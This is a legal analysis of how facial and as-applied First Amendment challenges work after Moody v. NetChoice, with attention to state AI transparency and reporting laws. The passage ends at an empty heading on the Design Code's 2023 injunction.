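# Facial and as-applied First Amendment challenges to AI transparency laws after Moody v. NetChoice

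## Facial and as-applied challenges before 2024

A facial challenge claims that a law, or one of its provisions, is invalid for everyone it covers. An as-applied challenge claims that a law is invalid as it applies to a particular party on that party's facts. Both are common under the First Amendment, which bars the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment also limits compelled speech, which is speech the government requires, including mandatory public reports. A company that must publish information about its AI systems can therefore bring either kind of challenge. Facial challenges have been harder to win since the Supreme Court decided Moody v. NetChoice, a social media case, in July 2024, but most of the rules the Court used there are decades older.

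California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks.

### One law, two lawsuits

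Suppose a state requires every business to post its street address on its website. The requirement is harmless for a bakery, which wants customers to find it, but dangerous for a counseling service that hides people from violent partners.

The counseling service could bring an as-applied challenge, asking a judge to stop the state from enforcing the duty against it. If the service won, the bakery would still have to post. The service could instead bring a facial challenge, asking the judge to strike the duty down for all ten thousand. Lawyers call each use of the law, such as enforcing the duty against the bakery, an application. The constitutional applications make up the law's "plainly legitimate sweep", a phrase that appears in nearly every case below.

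A facial challenge can target a single provision of a statute. In *Fact and Fiction About Facial Challenges*, Fallon (2011) treats a challenge to every application of one provision as a facial challenge to that provision, and notes that the Supreme Court routinely describes such challenges the same way. So if the invented statute also required businesses to list their opening hours, the counseling service could challenge the address requirement on its face without challenging the opening-hours requirement.

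A company brings a pre-enforcement suit before the government has tried to enforce the law against it. Marquette University Law School's *Facial v. As Applied Challenges* observes that facial claims tend to appear in these suits because the plaintiff often wants the court to block the whole statute. The plaintiff must still have standing, meaning a real stake in the dispute. Lyons (2024), in *NetChoice and the Art of the Facial Challenge*, gives the best practical reason for hearing such cases early, which is that few people will break a law to test it when the penalties are heavy. His example is Reno v. ACLU (1997), a facial challenge to a federal law that made it a crime to knowingly send indecent messages to minors online. Most speakers would have kept quiet rather than risk jail to learn what the law prohibited.

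Lawsuits are slow, so the plaintiff usually also asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case goes on. Federal judges weigh four factors: whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the balance of hardships favors it, and whether the order would serve the public interest. In speech cases, the first factor tends to decide the motion. To satisfy it, a company that brings only a facial claim must show that it will probably meet the facial standard.

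Judges also need a test for deciding whether a given application is constitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests for compelled disclosure, and much of the dispute is over which one applies. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker says. It requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, which the government rarely can. Central Hudson review applies to commercial speech, such as advertising, and requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Zauderer review, the most lenient, applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under Zauderer are upheld.

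### From Salerno to Hansen

Outside the First Amendment, the rule for facial challenges is strict. In United States v. Salerno (1987), the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid", which Hartnett (2012) treats as the standard statement of the general rule. Under that rule, the counseling service loses its facial challenge if the law can validly be applied to even one bakery, as it can here.

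The Court has long made an exception, known as overbreadth, for laws that restrict speech. Under a test that dates to Broadrick v. Oklahoma (1973), a court may strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged in relation to its plainly legitimate sweep. The Court allows this because people who fear punishment censor themselves, even when the government could not lawfully punish them, and most of them will never sue. In United States v. Stevens (2010), for example, the Court struck down a federal ban on images of animal cruelty because, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the wording was broad enough to reach some hunting videos.

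The overbreadth test is easier to satisfy than the Salerno test, but the plaintiff must still establish both the law's unconstitutional applications and its constitutional ones so that a court can compare them. If thirty of the ten thousand businesses have a good reason to hide their address, the counseling service can show only thirty unconstitutional applications against 9,970 constitutional ones, and it will lose. If four thousand have a good reason, it would have a serious case. The Court has never set a ratio at which a law becomes overbroad.

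The U.S. Supreme Court's fullest explanation before 2024 of why judges are reluctant to uphold facial challenges is in *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008). Washington's voters had passed an initiative that let each candidate name a "party preference" on the ballot and sent the top two primary candidates to the general election, regardless of party. A party could not stop a candidate it disliked from naming it. The state's Republican, Democratic and Libertarian parties sued as soon as the regulations were issued, before the state had printed any ballots. They argued that voters would mistake these candidates for the parties' nominees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington, agreed and struck down the entire initiative.

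The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that nobody knew what the ballot would look like. The state might print a disclaimer next to each preference, or mail explanations to voters. Because the state could run the election without confusing anyone, the facial challenge failed, and the parties would have to return with evidence in an as-applied case. Thomas also gave general reasons for disfavoring facial challenges. They often rest on speculation about a law not yet carried out. They lead judges to rule more broadly than the facts require. And they let courts strike down a law passed by voters or legislators before officials have had a chance to apply it constitutionally. In a footnote, he called overbreadth "strong medicine" and added that the Court generally withholds it from parties who fail to describe the instances of overbreadth they allege.

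Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Kennedy, thought all this irrelevant, because an unwanted candidate who attached himself to a party on the ballot would harm it however the state designed the page. *Frames of Reference and the "Turn to Remedy" in Facial Challenge Doctrine* (Walsh, 2009) argues that the two sides disagreed about the law of association, and in particular about whether voters' beliefs were relevant. Once the majority had decided that they were, the parties needed evidence that could not yet exist, and under the doctrine on facial challenges they lost without it. Walsh seems right, and the point carries over to disclosure laws. A judge can see a First Amendment defect by reading the statute if the defect lies in what the statute orders a company to say, but an early facial suit is likely to fail if the defect depends on how readers, regulators or customers will react.

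The last important decision before Moody came in a criminal case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Hansen* describes how Helaman Hansen ran a phony adult adoption scheme, promising immigrants that it would make them citizens. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that forbids "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. Hansen argued that the statute was overbroad because those words also covered a great deal of innocent speech, and that his conviction therefore could not stand. Read literally, the statute might reach someone who tells an undocumented relative to stay.

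The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in June 2023. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court read the statute to forbid only the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law. That reading removed most of the troubling applications, leaving little to weigh against the legitimate ones. Justice Barrett wrote that Hansen wanted the Court to discard too many legitimate uses of the law for "a speculative shot at the bad" (quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules that law criminalizing encouragement of illegal immigration is constitutional*, 2023). She added that anyone with a real grievance could sue later, since "as-applied challenges can take it from here."

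Hansen matters here mostly because it sets the order of analysis. The court must decide what the law covers before counting its unconstitutional applications, and a narrow reading at that first step can defeat an overbreadth claim by itself. A state defending a vaguely worded reporting duty therefore has good reason to propose a narrow reading.

### The charity donor case

Elections and immigration are not closely related to corporate reporting. The closest earlier disclosure case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which the challengers won outright.

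California requires charities that raise money in the state to register with its Attorney General. Over 100,000 were registered, and roughly 60,000 renewed each year. To renew, a charity had to submit its federal tax return, Form 990, with every attachment. One attachment, Schedule B, lists the names and addresses of the charity's major donors, meaning those who gave more than $5,000 in a tax year or, for some organizations, more than 2 percent of total contributions. The Attorney General's office was supposed to keep the schedules confidential.

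The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which promotes free markets and limited government, and the Thomas More Law Center, a public interest law firm whose causes include religious freedom, had been renewing their registrations since 2001. They either omitted Schedule B or blacked out the donors' names. The state did little about this until 2010, when it began sending out thousands of deficiency letters. When the two charities still refused to comply, the Attorney General threatened to suspend their registrations and fine their directors and officers. Each charity sued, challenging the rule both on its face and as applied to itself.

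The two charities won preliminary injunctions. The Ninth Circuit then held that its own precedent ruled out the facial claims, and it let the state collect the schedules so long as it did not publish them. The cases went back for two full trials before a judge, where the evidence strongly favored the charities. State officials testified that they rarely used Schedule B to audit or investigate anyone, and the judge found no concrete instance in which collecting the form in advance had helped an investigation. The state had also failed to keep the forms confidential. The Foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential schedules on the Attorney General's public website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. There was also evidence that the charities and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and physical violence.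 The judge barred the state from collecting the two plaintiffs' schedules, and the Ninth Circuit reversed again.

The Supreme Court sided with the charities by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts applied exacting scrutiny, a test from freedom of association cases that is slightly less demanding than strict scrutiny. The state must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. It must also tailor the rule narrowly to that interest, though it need not choose the least restrictive means. Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud is important. But the state was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities when only a few would ever face a complaint. Collecting it in advance was mainly a convenience, since the state could get the same information by subpoena or audit letter once it suspected a charity, and it had not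 considered those alternatives.

That reasoning could have supported an order limited to the two plaintiffs. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Kagan, wrote that she would have been sympathetic to such an order if it had rested on the majority's reading of the facts. She objected to the facial ruling because the plaintiffs had not shown that a substantial proportion of the people affected even wanted anonymity. California had similarly argued that many donors give to uncontroversial causes and are happy to have their names known.

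Roberts replied that the relevant facts were the same for every charity. The state never used the schedules to start an investigation, it had never looked at alternatives, and its interest in convenience was weak. He called the lack of tailoring "categorical". Some donors' willingness to be named was irrelevant, since the rule created an unnecessary risk of deterring the others. The federal tax authority already had the same forms, but that did not help the state's case.

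An overbreadth challenger ordinarily has to show how the law affects a great many other people. The plaintiffs in the charity case didn't have to, because the defect was in the state's own justification, which was the same for all 60,000 charities. But Roberts added that where a disclosure rule is narrowly tailored to an important interest, plaintiffs may have to prove that donors to a substantial number of organizations would face harassment.

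This approach also broke with the Court's usual practice of upholding disclosure rules and leaving exceptional objectors to sue for themselves. In an earlier ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court suggested that minor parties and their contributors could win a later as-applied case if they showed burdens like those in NAACP v. Alabama, a 1958 case in which members of a civil rights organization had faced economic reprisals and violence. Sotomayor warned that the new approach painted a "bull's-eye" on reporting requirements generally.

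The decision helps an AI developer by showing that a court can strike down on its face a disclosure law covering tens of thousands of organizations. But the right at stake was the donors' freedom to associate in private, which is quite different from a company's interest in not describing its own products. Nor did a majority agree to apply exacting scrutiny to every compelled disclosure. Only Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, while Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny and Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the question open. The charities also had evidence from two trials that the state did not use what it collected. A developer that sues before its first report is due will have no such evidence, because the state will not yet have received any reports.

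### Whether the distinction is real

Justice Thomas voted for the charities but did not join the part of the opinion on overbreadth. He thinks a court has no power to hold a law invalid for people who are not parties to the case, and he read the judgment as protecting only the two plaintiffs. His objection stems from an old question about whether "facial" describes a distinct kind of lawsuit.

Fallon argues that every constitutional challenge is as-applied in one sense, because American courts decide disputes between particular parties, and each challenge starts with someone who says that the government may not enforce a rule against her. Challenges differ in how broadly the court's reasons apply. He imagines a girl one day past sixteen who receives a mandatory life sentence for possessing an ounce of marijuana. She is an honor student with no record, her parents abused her, and she bought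 the drug for her father with his money. A judge could rule for her on all of those facts together, which would help almost nobody else. The judge could also rule that no one under eighteen may receive that sentence, which would help many people and leave the statute in force for adults. Fallon would call both rulings as-applied, though he admits that the label then covers very different things.

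The Supreme Court has sometimes said much the same. In *Citizens United* (2010), the plaintiff had agreed in the trial court to dismiss its facial challenge to a federal restriction on corporate political spending. The justices considered the law's facial validity anyway, reasoning that the trial court had addressed the issue and that any narrower ruling would chill political speech. The Court explained that the distinction between facial and as-applied challenges "goes to the breadth of the remedy employed by the Court", a line quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Justice Gorsuch repeated the idea in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, a 2019 death penalty case. *Facial and As-Applied Cruelty* (2019) quotes his explanation that the label affects how much invalidity a challenger must show and how broad the remedy is, but not the substantive rule.

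On this view, the test depends on the relief the plaintiff seeks. Drawing on the Court's cases, the Congressional Research Service adds that a challenger who seeks relief beyond its own circumstances must satisfy the facial standard "to the extent of that reach". A trade association seeking an order that protects every company under a statute must therefore meet that harder standard, even if it calls its claim as-applied.

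Even as a question of remedy, the distinction matters. Walsh examines a 2008 challenge to Indiana's voter identification law, Crawford v. Marion County Election Board, in which Justice Stevens wrote that the challengers bore a heavy burden because they wanted the whole statute struck down. Walsh suspects that the main effect of the facial label in that opinion was to make it harder for them to win. He would have courts ask whether every application of a law fails the constitutional test and, if only some do, prefer an injunction against those. Under the hypothetical address law, such an injunction would protect businesses that have a safety reason to hide their addresses, while bakeries would still have to post theirs.

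Fallon's more provocative claim is that the justices are wrong when they say, as they often do, that facial challenges are rare and disfavored. He and his assistants reviewed every case the Court decided in six terms between 1984 and 2009, and in each term the Court ruled on more facial challenges than as-applied ones. The facial challenges succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the as-applied challenges. Fallon concedes that sorting the cases took considerable judgment. The Court also picks most of its own cases, so the 44 percent is a poor guide to a company's chances in front of a trial judge. Still, the finding undercuts the notion that facial invalidation is extremely rare. Fallon explains persuasively that a court that gives a broad reason for its ruling, such as that a law is not tailored to its purpose, has condemned the law generally whether or not it uses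 the word "facial". The charity case, decided ten years later, fits that description closely.

The Court prefers as-applied challenges to facial ones, but Metzger (2009), in *Facial and As-Applied Challenges Under the Roberts Court*, points out that it has made little effort to describe what as-applied litigation involves. Metzger adds that the Court's various reasons for preferring it imply different sorts of claims. A company told that it should have sued over its own facts may therefore not know how specific those facts must be, or whether it must wait for a regulator to take action against it.

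A facial ruling also does not erase a statute from the books. Fallon explains that its force comes from the court's injunction, the rule that a losing party may not relitigate an issue it has lost, and precedent. He gives the example of a Massachusetts doctor who persuades the federal appeals court for New England that a national abortion statute is invalid on its face. Prosecutors could no longer charge that doctor, and trial courts in the region would have to dismiss charges against others. Prosecutors in the rest of the country could still bring charges under the statute. Likewise, a Ninth Circuit decision against a California disclosure law would bind federal trial judges in the western states, but a judge in New York hearing a challenge to a similar statute could find it persuasive or disregard it.

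## July 2024: the Supreme Court's decision in Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas each passed a law to stop large social media companies from suppressing users' posts. Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged both laws on their face. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether either law is constitutional. The decision matters to AI developers because the Court explained what a facial challenger has to prove, and because both laws require disclosures.

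### The Florida and Texas laws

Florida's law, S.B. 7072, covers online platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. Texas's law, H.B. 20, covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, if people use them mainly to post content for other users. It excludes email providers and sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves, such as news or sports. Even so, Goldman (2024) writes in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet* that the definitions in both laws undoubtedly reach services that look nothing like social media.

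Both laws restrict content moderation, which is the filtering, ranking, labeling and removal of users' posts. Florida requires platforms to moderate consistently and bars them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas bars them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Texas's solicitor general told the justices that a platform could take down every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not take down only the favorable ones.

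Both laws require platforms to disclose general information about moderation and to explain individual decisions to the users affected. Florida platforms must publish their moderation standards, and Texas platforms must tell the public how they target, promote and moderate content. A Florida platform that removes or alters a post has seven days to send the user a "thorough rationale" and to say how it found the material. A Texas platform must give its reason when it removes the post and must rule on any appeal within 14 days. Justice Alito, writing separately, noted that Florida users can sue for up to $100,000 per violation, plus other damages. In Texas, a successful plaintiff can get only a court order.

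Federal trial judges blocked both laws before they took effect, and then the appeals courts split. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it removes or demotes a post, and that Florida had no legitimate interest in correcting that judgment. It also blocked the duty to explain individual decisions, because it thought explaining millions of them a day would be unduly burdensome and would probably chill the platforms' speech. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that content moderation is not speech. It also upheld the duty to explain, reasoning that the platforms would only have to expand a complaint process they already ran. Both courts upheld the general disclosure requirements, and the Supreme Court left those rulings alone.

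### An argument about two web pages

In the lower courts, both sides argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, the personalized streams of posts and videos on those companies' best-known services. At oral argument, the justices asked whether the laws also affected other services and features, including Facebook's direct messages, Gmail's email filtering, Etsy's display of customer reviews, Venmo's payments between friends, and Uber's operations.

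Nobody could say exactly which services the laws covered. The U.S. Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, admitted that her team had wondered whether Florida's law covered direct messaging or Gmail. Texas's solicitor general understood his state's law to cover Facebook and YouTube, but did not know whether it covered anything more.

Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the lower courts had treated a facial challenge as if Facebook had sued over its News Feed alone. The Court therefore vacated both appeals court judgments and ordered the lower courts to analyze the facial challenges properly.

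### What a facial challenger has to prove

Kagan took the overbreadth test from Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta and United States v. Hansen. She insisted that courts actually compare a law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, and she explained how to do it.

A court first identifies the activities and actors that the law regulates. For the Texas law, it would list the covered companies and then each company's services, since one company may run a feed, a messaging service and an events calendar.

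The court then decides which of these applications violate the First Amendment. The same rule can be valid for one service and invalid for another. Facebook chooses and ranks posts for the News Feed, as an editor might, but it may exercise no such judgment when it carries private messages. If so, a ban on viewpoint discrimination would interfere with Facebook's own speech in the feed but not in the messages.

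Last, the court weighs the unconstitutional applications against the rest. The opinion is least clear about this step. After quoting the usual test, Kagan added that a law falls "only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones," which sounds stricter. In the earlier example of an invented law that made ten thousand businesses post their addresses, if four thousand had a good reason not to, the unconstitutional applications would be substantial in relation to the other six thousand but would not outweigh them. Kagan used both tests in the same passage, returned to the usual one at the end of the opinion, and never discussed the difference. States defending their laws will quote the stricter one.

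Justice Kagan left the lower courts to decide how much weight each application should get. The News Feed and the YouTube homepage might be "the principal things regulated," and should then be weighted accordingly. Or the parties might have focused on them for tactical reasons and ignored many valid applications. A challenger can therefore still argue that a law's main use matters more than a long list of marginal ones.

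The plaintiff carries the burden throughout, which Kagan described as a disadvantage of NetChoice's decision to challenge the laws as a whole. The burden remains even if the state doesn't raise it. Kagan thought none of the parties had focused on the facial standard in the lower courts, while Alito quoted passages from the states' briefs that raised it. The disagreement did not affect the outcome, because every justice thought the lower courts had to apply the standard anyway.

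The majority's finding that Texas's purpose was illegitimate did not help NetChoice either. Texas wanted to change the mix of views in the platforms' feeds, and Kagan wrote that the First Amendment does not let a state do that. In the charity donor case, a flaw in California's justification had been enough to defeat its rule for every charity. The difference seems to be that California's rule affected the same right at every charity. Texas's purpose is a problem only where the law interferes with expression, and the record did not show how often it would.

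### The duty to explain individual decisions

The majority discussed disclosure in little more than a sentence and a footnote. Kagan wrote that courts reviewing the duty to explain individual moderation decisions must ask, "as to each thing covered, whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression." She cited Zauderer, which sets a lenient test. The footnote added that courts should keep in mind that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they moderate their main feeds.

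Read together, the sentence and the footnote mean that the case depends on how the duty to explain affects moderation. Suppose a video site removes a billion abusive comments a year and must write to the author of each one. It may decide to leave more of them up, and the law would then have changed what the site expresses. A site that removes little would have few explanations to write and might not change its moderation. The burden therefore varies between companies, and even between one company's services, so a court cannot judge the duty by looking at YouTube alone.

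Alito's opinion, which Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined, examined the evidence in more detail. NetChoice had pointed to the billions of comments YouTube removes each year. Alito answered that if YouTube uses automated systems to find and remove them, it was not clear why disclosing the basis for each removal would discourage YouTube from removing them. He added that even if it would, the same might not be true of NetChoice's other members. Many platforms already notified users and heard appeals, and many had to give similar explanations under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Alito suggested that the lower courts look at whether that law had chilled the platforms' speech in Europe.

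This is a useful argument for a state defending an AI disclosure law. If developers already publish similar information, voluntarily or because a foreign law requires it, they will find it harder to prove that the state's version is unduly burdensome. The comparison is imperfect because a company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to leave out.

Moody left open whether Zauderer governs every disclosure duty imposed on a technology company. Thomas pointed out that the majority had assumed it applied. Both appeals courts had used it, and NetChoice had not contested it in the Florida appeal. Thomas accepted the assumption for now but wants the Court to reconsider Zauderer, because he doubts that compelling commercial speech is much less serious than suppressing it. A developer challenging an AI law can therefore still argue for a stricter test. It may need to, because a safety report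 is not tied to an editorial decision as a removal notice is. Under Moody's approach to the duty to explain, the developer would have to identify other expression that the report discourages, whereas under strict scrutiny it could object simply to having to speak.

### How the other justices viewed facial suits

Justice Barrett joined the majority in full but wrote separately to advise NetChoice to bring an as-applied challenge about the News Feed and the YouTube homepage if its members cared most about those services. Evaluating many different platforms and functions in a single facial case struck her as "a daunting, if not impossible, task."

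Justice Barrett's examples show that even one feed is hard to classify. If people decide to remove posts that take a certain position on public health and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user more of what the user already likes. She was also unsure about a platform whose owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" content and let the system decide what that means, because a human being may not have made the expressive choice. Foreign ownership could matter too, since foreign corporations located abroad have no First Amendment rights.

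The Volokh Conspiracy's *Making Sense of Justice Barrett's NetChoice Concurrence* calls the concurrence the most confounding of the opinions and questions why she did not mention such reservations in Hansen, which she wrote a year earlier. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett* reads the concurrence as advice to legislators as well as plaintiffs, since sprawling laws and sprawling lawsuits create the same difficulty. AEI's reading seems better because Hansen concerned two verbs in a criminal statute, whereas Florida's definition of a platform covers much of the internet.

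Justice Jackson agreed that the record was inadequate. In her view, courts must find out how the regulated activity actually functions before deciding whether it is expression. It is not enough to ask whether social media companies in general, or Facebook in particular, engage in expression, or to say that moderating the News Feed resembles editing a newspaper. She would not have gone on to apply the law to the News Feed, and she declined to join the parts of Kagan's opinion that did.

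Alito treated the facial test as a fraction, with the number of unconstitutional applications over the number of possible ones, and NetChoice had supplied neither number. It had not established which platforms the laws covered, what kinds of content appeared on them, or how they moderated it. The first omission particularly annoyed him. In the Florida case, NetChoice's declarations had identified only Etsy, Facebook and YouTube. At the Supreme Court, NetChoice said the law also covered Instagram, X, Pinterest, Reddit, Gmail and Uber, but it still had not produced a complete list.

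NetChoice argued that describing its members' moderation methods would help malicious users and reveal proprietary information. Alito replied that many platforms already published such descriptions, and that NetChoice could ask to file sensitive material under seal. Similarly, an AI developer that says a disclosure law would expose valuable secrets may have to show a judge, and probably the state's lawyers, what those secrets are.

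In a footnote to his opinion, Alito doubted that the relaxed overbreadth standard for facial challenges should apply. That standard exists to protect people who are not in court, and NetChoice appeared to represent all or nearly all of the companies that the laws regulated. NetChoice's own lawyer had said at argument that overbreadth was not the right test. The majority applied the relaxed standard anyway, and only three justices signed Alito's opinion. But his reasoning would apply readily to a frontier AI law that regulates a handful of large companies, particularly if most of them join the suit.

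Thomas would abolish facial challenges. He repeated his objection from the charity donor case, based on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. He also objected to two features of these suits. The state courts had not yet had a chance to interpret their own laws, so federal judges had to guess at their meaning. Neither plaintiff was a regulated platform, so both relied on associational standing, a trade group's right to sue on behalf of its members, which Thomas also doubts. He acknowledged in a footnote that a court may hear a claim labeled "facial" and grant relief to the plaintiff alone. No other justice joined his opinion.

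### What the Court decided and what it only advised

The Court held only that NetChoice had not shown that either law was invalid on its face, because nobody had carried out the required comparison. The rest of Kagan's opinion, including the discussion of why Texas could not enforce its law against the way Facebook and YouTube moderate their main feeds, is guidance for the lower courts. Five justices joined the entire opinion.

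Alito dismissed the guidance as "nonbinding dicta," meaning remarks the Court did not need to make to decide the case. Thomas added that the majority had done what it criticized the appeals courts for doing, by singling out two services among many and giving its views on those. Kagan defended the guidance on practical grounds. The Fifth Circuit had said that moderating a feed is not speech, and if the Court did not address that error, the Fifth Circuit would presumably repeat it and miscount the law's unconstitutional applications when weighing them against the constitutional ones.

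Langvardt and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice is a Blow to Silicon Valley's Litigation Strategy*, agree with Alito that the passage on feeds is dicta. They think the holding on facial challenges, which many readers dismissed as procedural, will matter more. As Lyons observes, the companies found much to like in the majority's endorsement of their editorial rights, but they lost. Lower court judges will hesitate to ignore what five justices said about the News Feed. But that guidance offers little to a company challenging a disclosure law, because it concerns the right to choose among other people's posts.

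### Is the standard too hard to meet?

Critics of the standard can cite its supporters on how hard it is to meet. Barrett thought meeting it might be impossible. EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the decision, predicts in *Far From a Punt, SCOTUS's NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech's Big Litigation* that the burden of building the record will be "crushing." If so, a company may have to obey an unconstitutional law for years while it gathers evidence about other companies' products, or else stay quiet to avoid the penalties, outcomes that overbreadth doctrine was supposed to prevent.

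As-applied suits are only a partial substitute for facial challenges. Langvardt and Rozenshtein, who generally approve of Moody, point out that internet companies change their products constantly, so a company that wins a ruling about one feature may need a new ruling when it redesigns that feature. A large platform also has so many activities that a properly narrow ruling may protect only a small part of it. AI developers could have the same problem because they often replace their models. A ruling that a state cannot demand certain facts about one model may not cover the next if the facts or the risks have changed.

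The Florida case suggests how long such a challenge can take. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that Judge Robert Hinkle, who first blocked the law in 2021, has considered an amended complaint and evidence from discovery, when each side must give the other information. Hinkle again wrote favorably about the platforms' First Amendment rights, but in June 2026 he denied both sides summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The case was still heading for trial five years after the first injunction, a delay Masnick blames on the Supreme Court.

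The companies fared worse in Mississippi. Shortly after Moody, Langvardt and Rozenshtein cited a trial judge's order against the state's age verification law for social media as proof that facial challenges could still succeed. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) vacated the order because the judge had not done the detailed factual analysis that Moody requires, so the companies lost their protection before any court had found the law constitutional.

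The main argument for the standard is that without it judges strike down laws on the basis of guesses. Langvardt and Rozenshtein explain that lawyers look for problems, so they bring the judge alarming hypothetical cases, and nobody describes the much larger number of cases in which the law would do no harm. The judge is then tempted to condemn the whole provision. Over time the courts issue many rulings on what states may not do and few on what they may do, so legislators have little guidance on how to write a valid law. EPIC complains more bluntly that NetChoice's strategy was to gloss over the differences between platforms.

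Both sides have a point, but NetChoice was partly responsible for the difficulty of these two cases. It chose to challenge the laws on their face, was slow to say which of its members they covered, and opposed the discovery Florida requested. The rest of the difficulty came from the laws' breadth. A statute that imposes one reporting duty on a few similar companies would require a much shorter list of applications, and a plaintiff might complete it in months. The critics are most persuasive about laws whose reach is uncertain. It is hard to see why a plaintiff should have to prove everything a law covers when the state's own lawyer did not know at oral argument before the Supreme Court.

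Courts have also applied the standard unevenly. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* criticizes the Ninth Circuit for rejecting most of a challenge to California's law on personalized feeds because the record wasn't thorough enough, but blocking one provision anyway.

### The record the Fifth Circuit asked for

The Fifth Circuit's order of November 7, 2024, in *NetChoice, L.L.C. v. Paxton* (available on FindLaw) gives the most detailed account of what *Moody* requires in the Texas case. Judge Andrew Oldham sent the case back to the trial court to determine which companies and which of their activities H.B. 20 covers, how each company moderates content in each of those activities, and how much having to explain its decisions would burden each company's expression.

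NetChoice argued that the trial judge could focus on the law's "heartland applications," meaning services like the News Feed. Oldham replied that this was the error the Supreme Court had identified. He wanted details even about different pages of the same site. If X's algorithms treat posts differently in its "For You" and "Following" feeds, for example, the judge has to consider the two feeds separately. It would also matter whether an algorithm only responds to what users click on or applies the company's own views about which speech to promote.

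Parts of this go beyond Moody. Oldham described the first step as finding "every hypothetical application" of the law, but Kagan had asked for its full set of applications and had left open how much weight the main ones deserve. No trial judge could list every hypothetical use of a law that regulates dozens of changing products. Oldham was right, however, that the plaintiffs could not win on the existing record, and he blamed them for how little evidence it contained. They had told the trial court that the issues were purely legal and had resisted discovery, and the judge had given Texas only 30 days to complete it.

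Oldham directed the trial judge to assess the duty to explain individual decisions by first asking whether each company is engaged in expression when it moderates a given service. If it is, the judge must assess how much the duty burdens that expression. NetChoice had argued that the precise burdens on particular websites were not material, but Oldham could not see how a judge could decide whether a burden was undue without considering it. Under this approach, a trade group challenging a disclosure law would need evidence from its members about staff time, cost and, above all, what the duty would lead them to stop saying or doing.

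None of this work applies to the general disclosures. In a footnote, Oldham noted that the Fifth Circuit had already upheld, on their face, H.B. 20's one-time disclosures and its twice-yearly transparency report requirement. The Supreme Court had not reviewed that ruling, and both sides agreed that it still bound the trial court. What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require is much closer to a regular public report on how a company runs its systems than to a notice to a user whose post was removed. A company bringing a facial challenge to an AI reporting law in the Fifth Circuit would therefore face an adverse precedent from the start.

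## August and September 2024: two reporting duties are blocked on their face

Within ten weeks of Moody, the Ninth Circuit approved facial injunctions against parts of two California laws, even though Moody had seemed to make it harder to defeat a whole statute in one lawsuit. Both injunctions stopped the state from making companies write reports. The same three judges heard the two appeals on July 17, 2024, sixteen days after Moody, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions. Neither plaintiff had surveyed the companies covered by the law it challenged.

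Reporting duties were the easiest provisions to challenge on their face because they usually give every company the same instructions. An order to write a report makes every company speak, and a judge can see that from the text of the statute. A rule about app design may restrict speech at one company and only conduct at another, so a court has to look at both.

### The Design Code's impact assessment

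California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The Act covers for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds if people under eighteen are likely to use their online services. Its main requirement was that a business write a report, called a Data Protection Impact Assessment, for each service, product or feature that children were likely to use.

According to the Ninth Circuit's August 2024 opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the business had to identify in the report any risk of "material detriment to children" from the way it handled data, and to consider eight questions where they applied. Four concerned whether the product's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, bring them into contact with harmful people, involve them in harmful conduct, or leave them open to exploitation. The other four concerned algorithms,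 targeted advertising, features that keep people using a product for longer, and the collection of sensitive personal information.

The business then had to record the risks it found and write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate them before any child used the product. The Attorney General could demand copies, which would stay confidential. The Act's penalties were $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A business that had substantially complied with the reporting duties would get written notice of any alleged violation and 90 days to fix it before the state could sue.

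### The 2023 injunction

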